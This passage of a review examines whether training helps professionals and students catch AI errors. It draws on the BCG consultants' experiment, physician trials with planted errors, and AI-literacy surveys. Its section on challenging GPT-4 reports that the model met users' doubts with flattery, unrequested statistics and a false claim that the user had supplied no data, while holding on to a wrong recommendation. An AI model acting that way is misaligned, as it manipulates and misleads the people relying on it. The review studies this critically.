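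People in this position are likely to become less suspicious, with some reason. Suppose they raise their threshold for rejecting an answer until they reject only 1 percent of right answers. If they can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before (a d′ of 1.53), they catch about 21 percent of the wrong ones, or roughly 4 of the 20. They then miss 16 errors instead of 8, even though they have lost none of their skill. Practice with frequent errors can teach people what errors look like, but it can't teach them how much checking is worthwhile when errors are rare, because that depends on how much harm a missed error does.

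The process-control experiments are somewhat encouraging because participants kept checking through long runs of good advice. But even a run of 20 correct diagnoses is short. At an error rate of 2 percent, there are on average 49 correct answers before each error, and at work those answers may be spread over weeks. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory sessions had only a few hours to produce effects that normally develop over months or years.

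An employer could keep the practice going by occasionally slipping a known error into real work and revealing it as soon as the person has accepted or rejected the answer. If the AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, planting one error in every 50 cases would double the number of errors people meet, and they would get immediate feedback on at least half of them. The employer would need a reliable way to withdraw each planted error before anyone used it, and would have to vary the errors, since people who learn to recognise the planted ones may get no better at catching the rest.

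## A field experiment with management consultants

In 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) gave several hundred of its consultants a business case that it expected GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to get wrong. One group had just taken half an hour of training, which warned them about using GPT-4 for this kind of problem. The trained consultants got the case wrong more often than colleagues who had GPT-4 but no training.

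*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) is the academic analysis of the experiment. The firm's own earlier account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), describes the training in more detail. The academic paper first came out as a working paper in September 2023 and was formally published in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, and today's models are far more capable. The results are therefore evidence about how professionals handle a wrong answer, not about how often a current model would give one.

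### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

The participants were 758 junior consultants, about 7 percent of the firm's consultants at that level. They volunteered, and their performance counted towards their annual bonus. They were randomly assigned to two kinds of work. 385 invented a new shoe and planned how to sell it, which GPT-4 was good at, and 373 worked on the case that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Within each group, participants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and the training. Everyone first did a similar task without AI.

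The case was about Kleding, an invented clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. The consultants had to tell its chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue, and give their reasons. They had a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with people at the company. Details in the interview notes pointed to a different brand from the one GPT-4 would recommend if someone just pasted in the instructions and files, though the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed. Candelon and colleagues explain that the designers made the case complex enough to ensure that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. A consultant could still find the right brand by reading the notes carefully or by prompting GPT-4 to analyze the problem better.

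BCG uses cases like this in job interviews, so the consultants had all shown that they could solve them. Unlike the Estonian pupils, they had both the material to check the AI's answer and the skill to replace it with their own. They only had to suspect the answer, decide to check it, and trust their own reading of the notes.

### Half an hour of training

The training had three parts, which Candelon and colleagues call "tell, show, and do". Consultants heard about good practices for using GPT-4, saw them applied to a sample task, and then tried GPT-4 on the task they had just completed without it. Consultants about to do the Kleding case also learned about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve business problems. They saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and were cautioned against relying heavily on it for such tasks.

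So the training combined instruction in prompting with a failure briefing and a little practice. The caution was unusually relevant because it described a type of task on which GPT-4 often failed, and the consultants' next task was of that type. But a caution about a type of task doesn't identify which part of an answer to doubt. An instruction to compare GPT-4's recommendation with every interview would have been more specific.

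Candelon and colleagues don't report how much of the half hour was spent on the caution. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the training simply as an overview of prompt engineering, with videos and documents on using GPT-4 effectively, which suggests that prompting was the main subject.

### Results

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
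| Average time on the case | 2,260 seconds | 1,853 seconds | 1,571 seconds |
| Coherence of the answer (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 made the consultants less accurate. Each group that had it did significantly worse than the group without it, and their combined accuracy was 65 percent, 19 percentage points lower. (The firm's report gives the drop as 23 percent, because 19 points is 23 percent of the 84.5 percent accuracy of the group without GPT-4.) According to Candelon and colleagues, even the consultants who had done best on the first task were 17 percent less accurate with GPT-4.

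Not all the wrong answers came from over-reliance on GPT-4, because 15.5 percent of the consultants without AI also chose the wrong brand. As a rough illustration, suppose everyone with GPT-4 either adopted its wrong recommendation or did as well as the people without AI. Then about 16 percent of the untrained consultants and 29 percent of the trained ones would have adopted it. If every wrong answer came from GPT-4, the shares would be 29 and 40 percent. Some of the trained consultants must have challenged GPT-4's output, since 60 percent of them got the case right, although Candelon and colleagues write that even participants who had received a warning did not.

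Graders who did not know which brand was right scored each answer for coherence, judging only how clear, persuasive and well argued it was. The trained consultants scored highest, but across all answers their lead over the untrained consultants could be due to chance (p = .098). The trained consultants' answers were significantly more coherent among people who chose the right brand (p = .007), but not among those who chose the wrong one.

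The comparison with people who had no AI is more worrying for anyone who reviews such work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that wrong answers written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7 for coherence, while right answers written without it scored just under 6. A manager who chose between memos by how well they were argued would often have picked the wrong brand.

### Did the training do harm?

Candelon and colleagues report that the trained consultants did "considerably worse" than the untrained ones. The gap of 10.6 percentage points is large but uncertain. If the trained consultants had been right as often as the untrained ones, 13 more of them would have chosen the right brand (88 instead of 75).

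The standard error of a difference between two percentages depends on the percentages and the size of the groups:

√(0.600 × 0.400 ÷ 125 + 0.706 × 0.294 ÷ 119) ≈ 0.061

The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 22 points worse with training to 1 point better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues get p-values between .08 and .10, depending on whether they adjust for things such as performance on the first task, so the difference isn't statistically significant by the usual standard of .05. If training really lowers accuracy by 10.6 points, an experiment would need about 310 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and this one had fewer than 130.

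The interval includes a lot of possible harm and almost no benefit, though, so it doesn't show that the training made no difference. GPT-4 lowered the untrained consultants' accuracy by 14 points, and even at the favourable end of the interval, the training would have recovered only about a tenth of that. The evidence that this training failed to protect people on this case is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it harmed them.

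The experiment was also an easy test of the training. GPT-4's first answer to the Kleding case was wrong for everybody, so even indiscriminate distrust would have raised accuracy, as long as people then read the notes for themselves. The training still didn't raise accuracy. The experiment can't show how the training affected people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it had no similar case on which GPT-4 was right.

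A bigger limitation is that there was only one case. Testing 244 consultants with GPT-4 gives a more reliable picture of how BCG's junior consultants would do on the Kleding case, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary from case to case. If the decisive clue had been in the spreadsheet, or if GPT-4 had found it when asked to reread the interviews, better prompting might have helped. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single task of this kind is a limitation.

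The training did help on work that GPT-4 was good at. Consultants inventing a shoe scored 4.38 out of 10 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with GPT-4 and training. Training added far less than GPT-4 itself, but the gain was statistically significant (p = .014). The evidence was weaker when design experts graded the same answers (p between .05 and .07), and there was no significant difference in a separate analysis of how creative the individual shoe ideas were. Still, a company that tested its training only on tasks like this would probably have concluded that it worked.

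### Why training might backfire

Candelon and colleagues suggest that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4, but they present no measurements of confidence to support this conjecture. It is plausible, since half an hour of tips could easily make people feel like skilled users before they are. The caution might also have contributed, if people felt that knowing about the danger would protect them from it. Surveys discussed later provide some separate evidence on whether people who know more about AI overrate their own judgment.

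Another possibility is that the trained consultants spent too little time on the case. They finished significantly sooner than the untrained consultants (p = .022), by almost five minutes, which is enough time to reread some interview notes. The difference grows to six and a half minutes after adjusting for how fast each person did the first task. But they may have finished sooner because they relied on GPT-4, since someone who accepts its recommendation has less left to do.

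Training doesn't seem to have made people faster in general. On the shoe tasks, the trained consultants took about four minutes longer than the untrained ones to reach the last question, although the difference could be due to chance. So they probably didn't save time on the Kleding case just because they used GPT-4 more efficiently. It would help to know whether the trained consultants who chose the right brand also finished early, because if they did, haste is a poor explanation for the errors.

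The practice may also have built trust in GPT-4. Trained consultants tried it on a problem they had just solved by hand, so they could compare its answer with their own. If it did well, or merely sounded convincing, they had a new reason to trust it on the next problem. If it failed, they had the kind of experience that made the engineering students in the life-support simulation check more carefully. Candelon and colleagues don't report how well GPT-4 did in these trial runs, or whether anyone told the consultants the right answer.

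The results on the shoe tasks fit this explanation, because trained consultants left more of GPT-4's wording unchanged than untrained ones did. Candelon and colleagues report that consultants on these tasks fell about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking for every 10 percent by which their answers departed from GPT-4's draft. If the training made people more willing to accept whatever GPT-4 wrote, it would have improved their work on the shoe tasks and damaged it on the Kleding case. In signal detection terms, it would have raised their threshold for rejecting an answer without changing their discernment, the opposite of the Estonian lesson's apparent effect.

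However, better prompts also produce drafts that need less editing, so people who left the wording alone did not necessarily trust the AI more. Different people also did the two kinds of work, and only those with the Kleding case received the caution about problem-solving.

Another possible explanation is that some of the trained consultants were tired, since they had done half an hour more work than the others by the time they opened the case.

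The experiment can't separate these explanations because every trained consultant received all of the training. The firm would have needed one group given only the prompting advice and another given only the caution to find out which part did harm, if any did. The prompting advice or the practice seems more likely to have done harm than the caution, since warnings in earlier experiments rarely made people follow wrong advice more often. Candelon and colleagues say their result does not mean all training is ineffective. They recommend training that directly addresses the biases that lead people to over-rely on AI, but they did not test it.

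### Challenging GPT-4 in the chat

A cautious consultant might ask GPT-4 to justify its recommendation. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when consultants did this, using logs from those working on the Kleding case. The logs contained 4,339 prompts, according to Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

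Walsh reports that 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a study of 244 consultants. The two numbers are probably compatible, because 244 consultants in total had GPT-4 for this case. If so, only about 30 percent of them questioned its answer in the chat. Others may have checked it against the interview notes, which the logs would not show.

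When consultants did question the answer, GPT-4 usually produced more support for it. Walsh describes a typical sequence in which the first challenge brought more statistics in favour of the original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, offered compliments and promised transparency, but kept the same recommendation. Further challenges brought a wider mix of arguments, including claims to credibility and appeals to partnership with the user. In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the replies sometimes contained large amounts of unrequested data and analysis.

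This matters for training because questioning the AI seems like what a careful user should do, and both the Estonian lesson and the French workshop encouraged it. A follow-up question works well when an answer is vague or incomplete, but it is a poor test of whether a clear recommendation is right, because the model that made the mistake also writes the defence. Candelon and colleagues point out that GPT-4 wrote its rationale after its recommendation, instead of deriving the recommendation from the rationale. Many participants still told the researchers that the rationale was very convincing.

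Randazzo and colleagues describe what GPT-4 wrote, but their description doesn't show how much it changed anyone's mind. The consultants who challenged GPT-4 weren't a random selection, and may have been more careful than the rest, or more confused. To measure the effect of the arguments, researchers would have to vary GPT-4's replies at random, for example by giving some people a bare answer and others a long defence, then compare how many in each group chose the right brand.

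Downes, a writer on education technology, raises two further objections. First, the study used a model from 2023. Later models may respond to challenges quite differently, and a model that gave way at every challenge would create the opposite problem, because users could talk it out of right answers. Second, the case may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 was only defending a reasonable view, as a business student might.

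The second objection would also affect the main experiment, since following GPT-4 is only over-reliance if GPT-4 was wrong. But 84.5 percent of the consultants who worked without AI independently chose the same brand out of three, which is strong evidence that the documents favoured that brand. It's weaker evidence that a real company would have done best by investing in it, because the consultants and the graders from BCG had learned to analyse cases at the same firm.

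According to Walsh, the researchers recommend training employees to recognise these persuasive tactics and to check facts outside the chat. They also suggest prompting for neutral, academic answers and using separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output. Checking outside the chat is the most promising for the Kleding case, because the decisive evidence was in the interview notes. Recognising persuasive tactics is less useful because right answers can come with the same statistics and flattery, so someone who rejects every heavily defended answer would reject some right ones too. No experiment has yet tested any of this advice by comparing trained and untrained employees.

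### Other workplace trials

Few other workplace trials have measured whether training helps employees catch AI errors. Workplace trials from 2026 tend to include either training or AI errors for employees to catch, but not both.

Fortune (2026) reports a newer experiment in which BCG asked more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals to assess a document containing several mistakes. Everyone got the same document, but some people thought a human employee had written it, some an AI tool and some an AI employee. *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, which appears to be the registration for this experiment, lists error detection as an outcome. So researchers can count the errors that professionals catch in a realistic document. But the experiment varied what people believed about the author and did not test any training. Researchers could use the same method to test a course on AI if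 they also counted the correct passages that people flagged as mistakes.

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft, did test training, in a field experiment with 388 employees of a large American retailer who all had the same AI tool. Some received "partnership training", which encouraged them to treat AI as a partner in thinking, and this was associated with higher quality among the best individual documents. Others had to follow a set procedure for using the AI in pairs, and they wrote far fewer documents, of lower quality, than people who could use the tool as they liked. These results measure what people produced with AI, not how many of its mistakes they noticed.

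*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) comes closer in its aims. It describes a randomized experiment in which people followed a short, self-directed programme to improve their skills, for example over three working days. The skill it calls AI interaction competence includes checking AI output for accuracy and bias. But it also includes writing precise prompts, which can raise performance even if people check nothing.

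The quality of the finished work is a poor measure of how many errors people catch. On the Kleding case, the trained consultants gave the most coherent answers but also chose the wrong brand most often, so the training would have looked like a success if BCG had graded only how well they argued.

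## Trials with physicians trained in AI

The consultants' half hour of training may have been too short. Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan have run three randomized trials with physicians who had already taken a course on AI. The course lasted 20 hours in at least two of the trials. Physicians also know their subject, so they should be able to recognise a bad diagnosis if they look for one. Because everyone in these trials had taken a course, the results show how trained physicians respond to a language model, but not how the training affected them.

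### Planted errors in three of six cases

Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which was later published in *NEJM AI*. The physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

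The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their normal reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

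Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the participants' diagnostic reasoning on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group that received unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and the group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent of cases with planted errors.

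If these averages cover all six cases, as they appear to, they understate the effect of the planted errors on the three altered cases. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the physicians' first choice was right in about 62 percent of the altered cases and 90.5 percent of the others, which averages to about 76 percent. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The averages therefore include physicians who never read the advice, and the effect on those who did was probably larger.

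Half of the advice in the altered set was wrong, an unrealistically high share, so a physician who noticed one planted error had good reason to doubt the rest.

### The missing untrained group

The trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented almost half of the harm, but if they would have lost 14, it prevented none. Sánchez (2026) makes the same point in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

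Researchers could randomly assign physicians to take the course before or after the test, then give half of each group planted errors. The effect of the course would be how much the planted errors lower untrained physicians' scores minus how much they lower trained physicians' scores. The researchers would also need to report scores on the unaltered cases separately.

Such a trial would have to be much larger. Judging by the width of the confidence interval above, a trial with 22 physicians in each of the four groups would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the course's effect only if the course reduced the harm by about 11 or 12 points. To have the same chance of detecting a 7-point reduction, a trial would need about 240 physicians in total.

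The trial also had no group without AI, which makes the 14-point difference harder to interpret. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases. A physician who spotted and rejected all three planted errors would have had to diagnose those cases alone, and would probably still have scored lower than a colleague with good advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. Comparing how often physicians with and without AI advice gave the planted diagnoses would separate the two effects.

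### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object instead that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source, so the lower scores may have nothing to do with automation. A physician might have made the same mistake after reading a misleading referral letter or talking to a confident but mistaken colleague.

This objection concerns the explanation for the lower scores, not the scores. Physicians who accept wrong answers from an AI are over-relying on it, even if they would have accepted the same answers from a colleague. But calling this automation bias implies that they follow the advice because it comes from a machine, and Qazi and colleagues did not vary the source of the advice.

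The decisive experiment would give physicians the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Sánchez describes one such experiment, in which the wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount under either label. This result supports the objection, but giving both groups the same advice leaves out differences between chatbots and colleagues that may matter in practice. A chatbot is always available, and it will produce a fluent paragraph on a subject about which a colleague would admit to knowing little.

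If the label makes no difference, lessons on how language models work may address the wrong problem. Physicians might gain more from a habit that protects against bad advice from any source, such as writing down their own diagnosis first and then looking for findings that the advice doesn't explain. A course on AI could still help by persuading physicians that a language model's advice is less reliable than it sounds.

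### The benefit of access

In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the Lahore researchers measured what trained physicians gain from a model without planted errors. They randomly assigned 60 physicians to diagnose up to six cases in 75 minutes, with either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4o. Among the 58 who finished, physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4 percent and those without it 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

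This gain is about twice the 14-point loss in the trial with planted errors, but only half of the cases in that trial contained an error. If the whole loss fell on those cases, it was about 28 points per altered case, almost exactly the same size as the gain from access to the model. Bad advice would then have left physicians about where they would have been with no advice. This calculation is rough, because it combines two trials with different participants and possibly different cases, but it does show that the trial with planted errors is weak evidence that physicians do worse with a model than without one.

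Average scores also don't show how much harm different errors can do. A more complete list of possible causes for a rash can raise the average, but it doesn't make up for a missed heart attack.

The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who had access to it. The physicians may have under-relied on the model by rejecting, or never asking for, some of its correct suggestions. But the grading also rewarded thorough lists of evidence, which a language model produces easily and a busy physician may not bother to write. According to LUMS, the physicians did better than the model in 31 percent of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed.

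Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show that physicians need AI education, though they may. The researchers nonetheless conclude that their result underscores the need for it, and LUMS states that training in evaluating AI output is essential.

Comparing the trial in Pakistan with an earlier American one doesn't show whether the course helped. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, without testing any training. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, not a significant difference. The lack of a course may not be why the American physicians gained so little, because those in Pakistan scored only 43 percent without a model and so had far more room to improve. The trials also used different models and took place in different health systems.

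### Showing physicians which answers to doubt

A general course on AI can't teach physicians which specific recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding that information helps. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the advice offered to all of them contained planted errors in three of the cases.

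Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light and based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

So trained physicians could still improve when they had better information about each answer. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the improvement, since the benchmark figure was the same for every case, but the trial tested the two cues only together. The researchers planted the errors by altering what ChatGPT wrote, which may have made the method look more effective than it is. Other models had a good chance of noticing that something was wrong with the altered text, but they may be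 less likely to notice an error that ChatGPT makes by itself, because they may make the same one.

AI courses more often advise people to check the sources, but this can also lead to mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then read CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

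The table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first. The last two rows show discernment and the threshold for rejecting advice, both calculated from the group averages.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
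| d′ | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| c (higher means readier to reject) | −0.6 | 0.9 |

Physicians who thought a source supported CORA's answer became far more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. This was reasonable, because CORA was right 93 percent of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one source supportive, compared with 66 percent when most did not. But when physicians had the correct answer and thought a source supported CORA's wrong one, they gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases.

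The numbers are small, and the physicians' judgments were not randomly assigned. A physician already partly persuaded by a wrong answer may judge its source more favorably, although Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge the source separately from the answer. The study also did not test training. Still, as in the life-support simulation, looking at the evidence was not enough. These physicians also needed to notice when a source was about a slightly different condition or did not fully support the claim.

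### Students with little to check against

Medical students are easier to recruit than physicians for experiments on teaching, but they know less medicine. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for second-year students who had not yet begun clinical placements. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot and rated how much it had influenced them.

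Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. The weakest students gained the most, which would be expected even by chance because students who start near the bottom have little room to get worse. Every student had heard the lecture, so the exercise can't show whether more than 26 would have become less accurate without it.

Hayden and colleagues found that students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They conclude from this that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. But the students were rating how much the AI had influenced them, and both groups were right that it had. To find out whether students could tell helpful influence from harmful, the researchers would have to ask how confident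 they were in each change.

A randomized trial in China shows that wrong explanations can badly affect students at this stage. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, had 111 medical students answer 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third of the students saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI-generated explanations, and a third saw misleading ones that often started from accurate premises and reached a false conclusion. The table uses figures from Solan (2026), in *Study*. Its second row is the share of answers that were wrong multiplied by the share of those wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation.

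| | No explanation | Correct | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Chose the wrong option that the misleading explanation promoted | 20% | 23% | 64% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Unlike the trial with planted errors, this study included students who received no explanation. The fall from 21 to 9 percent therefore reflects harm from the explanation, not just the loss of good advice. Students moved towards the specific answer that the explanation supported, and became more confident as they did.

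However, the correct explanations had strangely little effect. Students followed the misleading explanations 64 percent of the time, but gave the right answer after a correct one only 23 percent of the time. If they couldn't tell right explanations from wrong ones, they should have followed both about equally often. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more clearly to one option. If so, the trial overstates how much more influence misinformation has than good advice.

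The students also had almost no knowledge of their own to check the explanations against. Without help, they did about as well as guessing, which would give 20 to 25 percent if the questions had the usual four or five options. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, add that the test was artificial and had no supervisor, whereas students on a ward can ask a senior doctor.

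Teng and colleagues call for more teaching of critical appraisal but did not test any such teaching. Students who are guessing may benefit more from learning more medicine. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong AI explanations lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21 percent, while physicians' accuracy held steady. People with more clinical experience were better at resisting bad explanations.

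### Radiology, pathology and nursing

Experience only partly protected radiologists from AI errors in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, so the radiologists had in effect practised trusting it.

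AI can also mislead physicians by missing a finding. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers caught a median of 71 percent of certain cancers when working alone, but only 39 percent with an AI that failed to flag them. As with the simulated pilots, a lesson on doubting the AI's output would not obviously help people notice what it omits.

These would be natural places to test teaching, but none of the three fields appears to have a trial that randomizes the teaching itself. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and cites only one randomized trial relevant to whether training protects against automation bias, the one with planted errors described above. The search was selective and excluded preprints, so it could have missed other trials.

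*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance can lead pathologists to make clinically important errors, and recommends teaching pathologists about AI's limits early, especially young ones. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) asked final-year students to judge ten GPT-3.5 answers, half of them wrong, and to say which earlier training had helped. Students may not know what helped them, and the survey did not assign them to different types of training.

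*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* studied nurses at one Romanian hospital. Nurses with earlier training were more likely to use the AI warning system according to procedure, but the link weakened when the researchers accounted for the nurses' knowledge of AI law. A nurse can also follow the procedure and still not notice a false alarm or a deterioration the system missed.

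A hospital could run the missing trial fairly cheaply. Radiology and pathology departments keep old scans and slides for which they now know the correct diagnosis. A department that plans to train all its staff could randomly choose who takes the course first. Before the rest take it, everyone would read the same set of old cases with AI suggestions, some of which are wrong. Repeating the test with new cases six months later would show whether any benefit lasts, but some staff would have to wait until after that second test to take the course.

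## Surveys and correlations between AI literacy and judgment

Researchers can measure how much people already know about AI and, without running a trial, see whether those who know more judge its answers better. Such comparisons can show whether knowledge and good judgment usually go together, but they can't settle whether teaching works, because people who know a lot about AI also differ from others in education, skill and experience.

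### Overestimating one's own score

One widely cited result seems to count against AI literacy. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 American adults use ChatGPT-4o to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to message ChatGPT at least once per problem, rate their confidence in each answer, and estimate at the end how many they had got right.

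On average, participants solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and people without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5. Participants then rated their own AI literacy in a 31-item questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. A second study offered a bonus for accurate estimates and compared 245 people who had ChatGPT with 207 who did not.

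The table gives the correlations for people with ChatGPT. The first study's result is before the slash and the second study's is after it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

| Self-rated AI literacy | Overestimate of own score | Actual score | Telling own right answers from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21* / 0.20* | −0.06 / −0.04 | −0.10 / −0.21* |
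| Critical appraisal | 0.10 / 0.14* | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.03 / −0.12 |
| Practical use | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.05 / −0.15* |

In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores by more. The effect is small, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge. The average person overestimated their score by almost four problems, and someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated theirs by roughly 0.7 or 0.8 of a problem more.

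The other two columns matter more for error detection. ChatGPT got about a third of the problems wrong, so participants had plenty of errors to catch, but those with higher self-rated literacy did not score significantly higher. With about 245 people in each comparison, the studies could have missed a small benefit. The score also depends on how well people reason and write prompts, not only on how well they catch errors.

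The last column comes closer to measuring discernment. It is based on the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. That probability averaged 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.4. People rated their confidence in their own final answers, but many of those answers came straight from ChatGPT. In the first study, 59 percent of participants described relying on it heavily. People who considered themselves good at critically appraising AI were no better at knowing which of their answers were right.

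These results don't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. In the second study, people without ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.9 problems, about as much as people who had it. The literacy questionnaire also came after the problems, so people who thought they had done well may have rated their AI skills higher. Some people also rate themselves highly on everything, and that alone would produce the pattern in the table, where self-rated literacy is linked to estimated scores but not to actual scores.

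The result therefore only weakly supports the suggestion that training made BCG's consultants overconfident. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, draws a stronger lesson in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, saying that AI literacy may be very technical and does not really help people interact fruitfully with AI. Technical understanding has the strongest link with overestimation in the table, but the difference between it and critical appraisal could be due to chance.

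Overconfidence doesn't always lead to over-reliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues with 249 participants, in which those who overrated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. People may reject good advice when they overrate their own reasoning, and accept bad advice when they overrate what they and the AI produce together.

### Programmers who received bad advice

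A better test is to give people bad advice and see what they do with it. Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) did this with programmers in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*. According to BISE's *Registered Reports*, the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected their data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

The published protocol, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, called for at least 550 Americans with programming skills. They would complete an AI-literacy scale, then do three short programming tasks in Python. For each task, they would write their own code, see a suggestion from the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, revise their code if they wished, and then learn how well both versions had performed. The suggestions for the first and last tasks would be good, but on the second task, half of the participants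 would get a suggestion that didn't work.

The bad suggestions used columns that did not exist in the data file, because Copilot had no access to the file and guessed the column names. In the protocol's example, the suggestion listed eight columns, three of them invented. Participants could see what the file contained, so they could find the error by comparing the suggestion with the file.

Leffrang and colleagues found that AI-literate people took less advice, especially when it was bad but also when it wasn't. Higher AI literacy therefore went with both better discernment and more general suspicion. This result is more encouraging than the one from the logic problems, where self-rated literacy had no clear link with getting the answer right.

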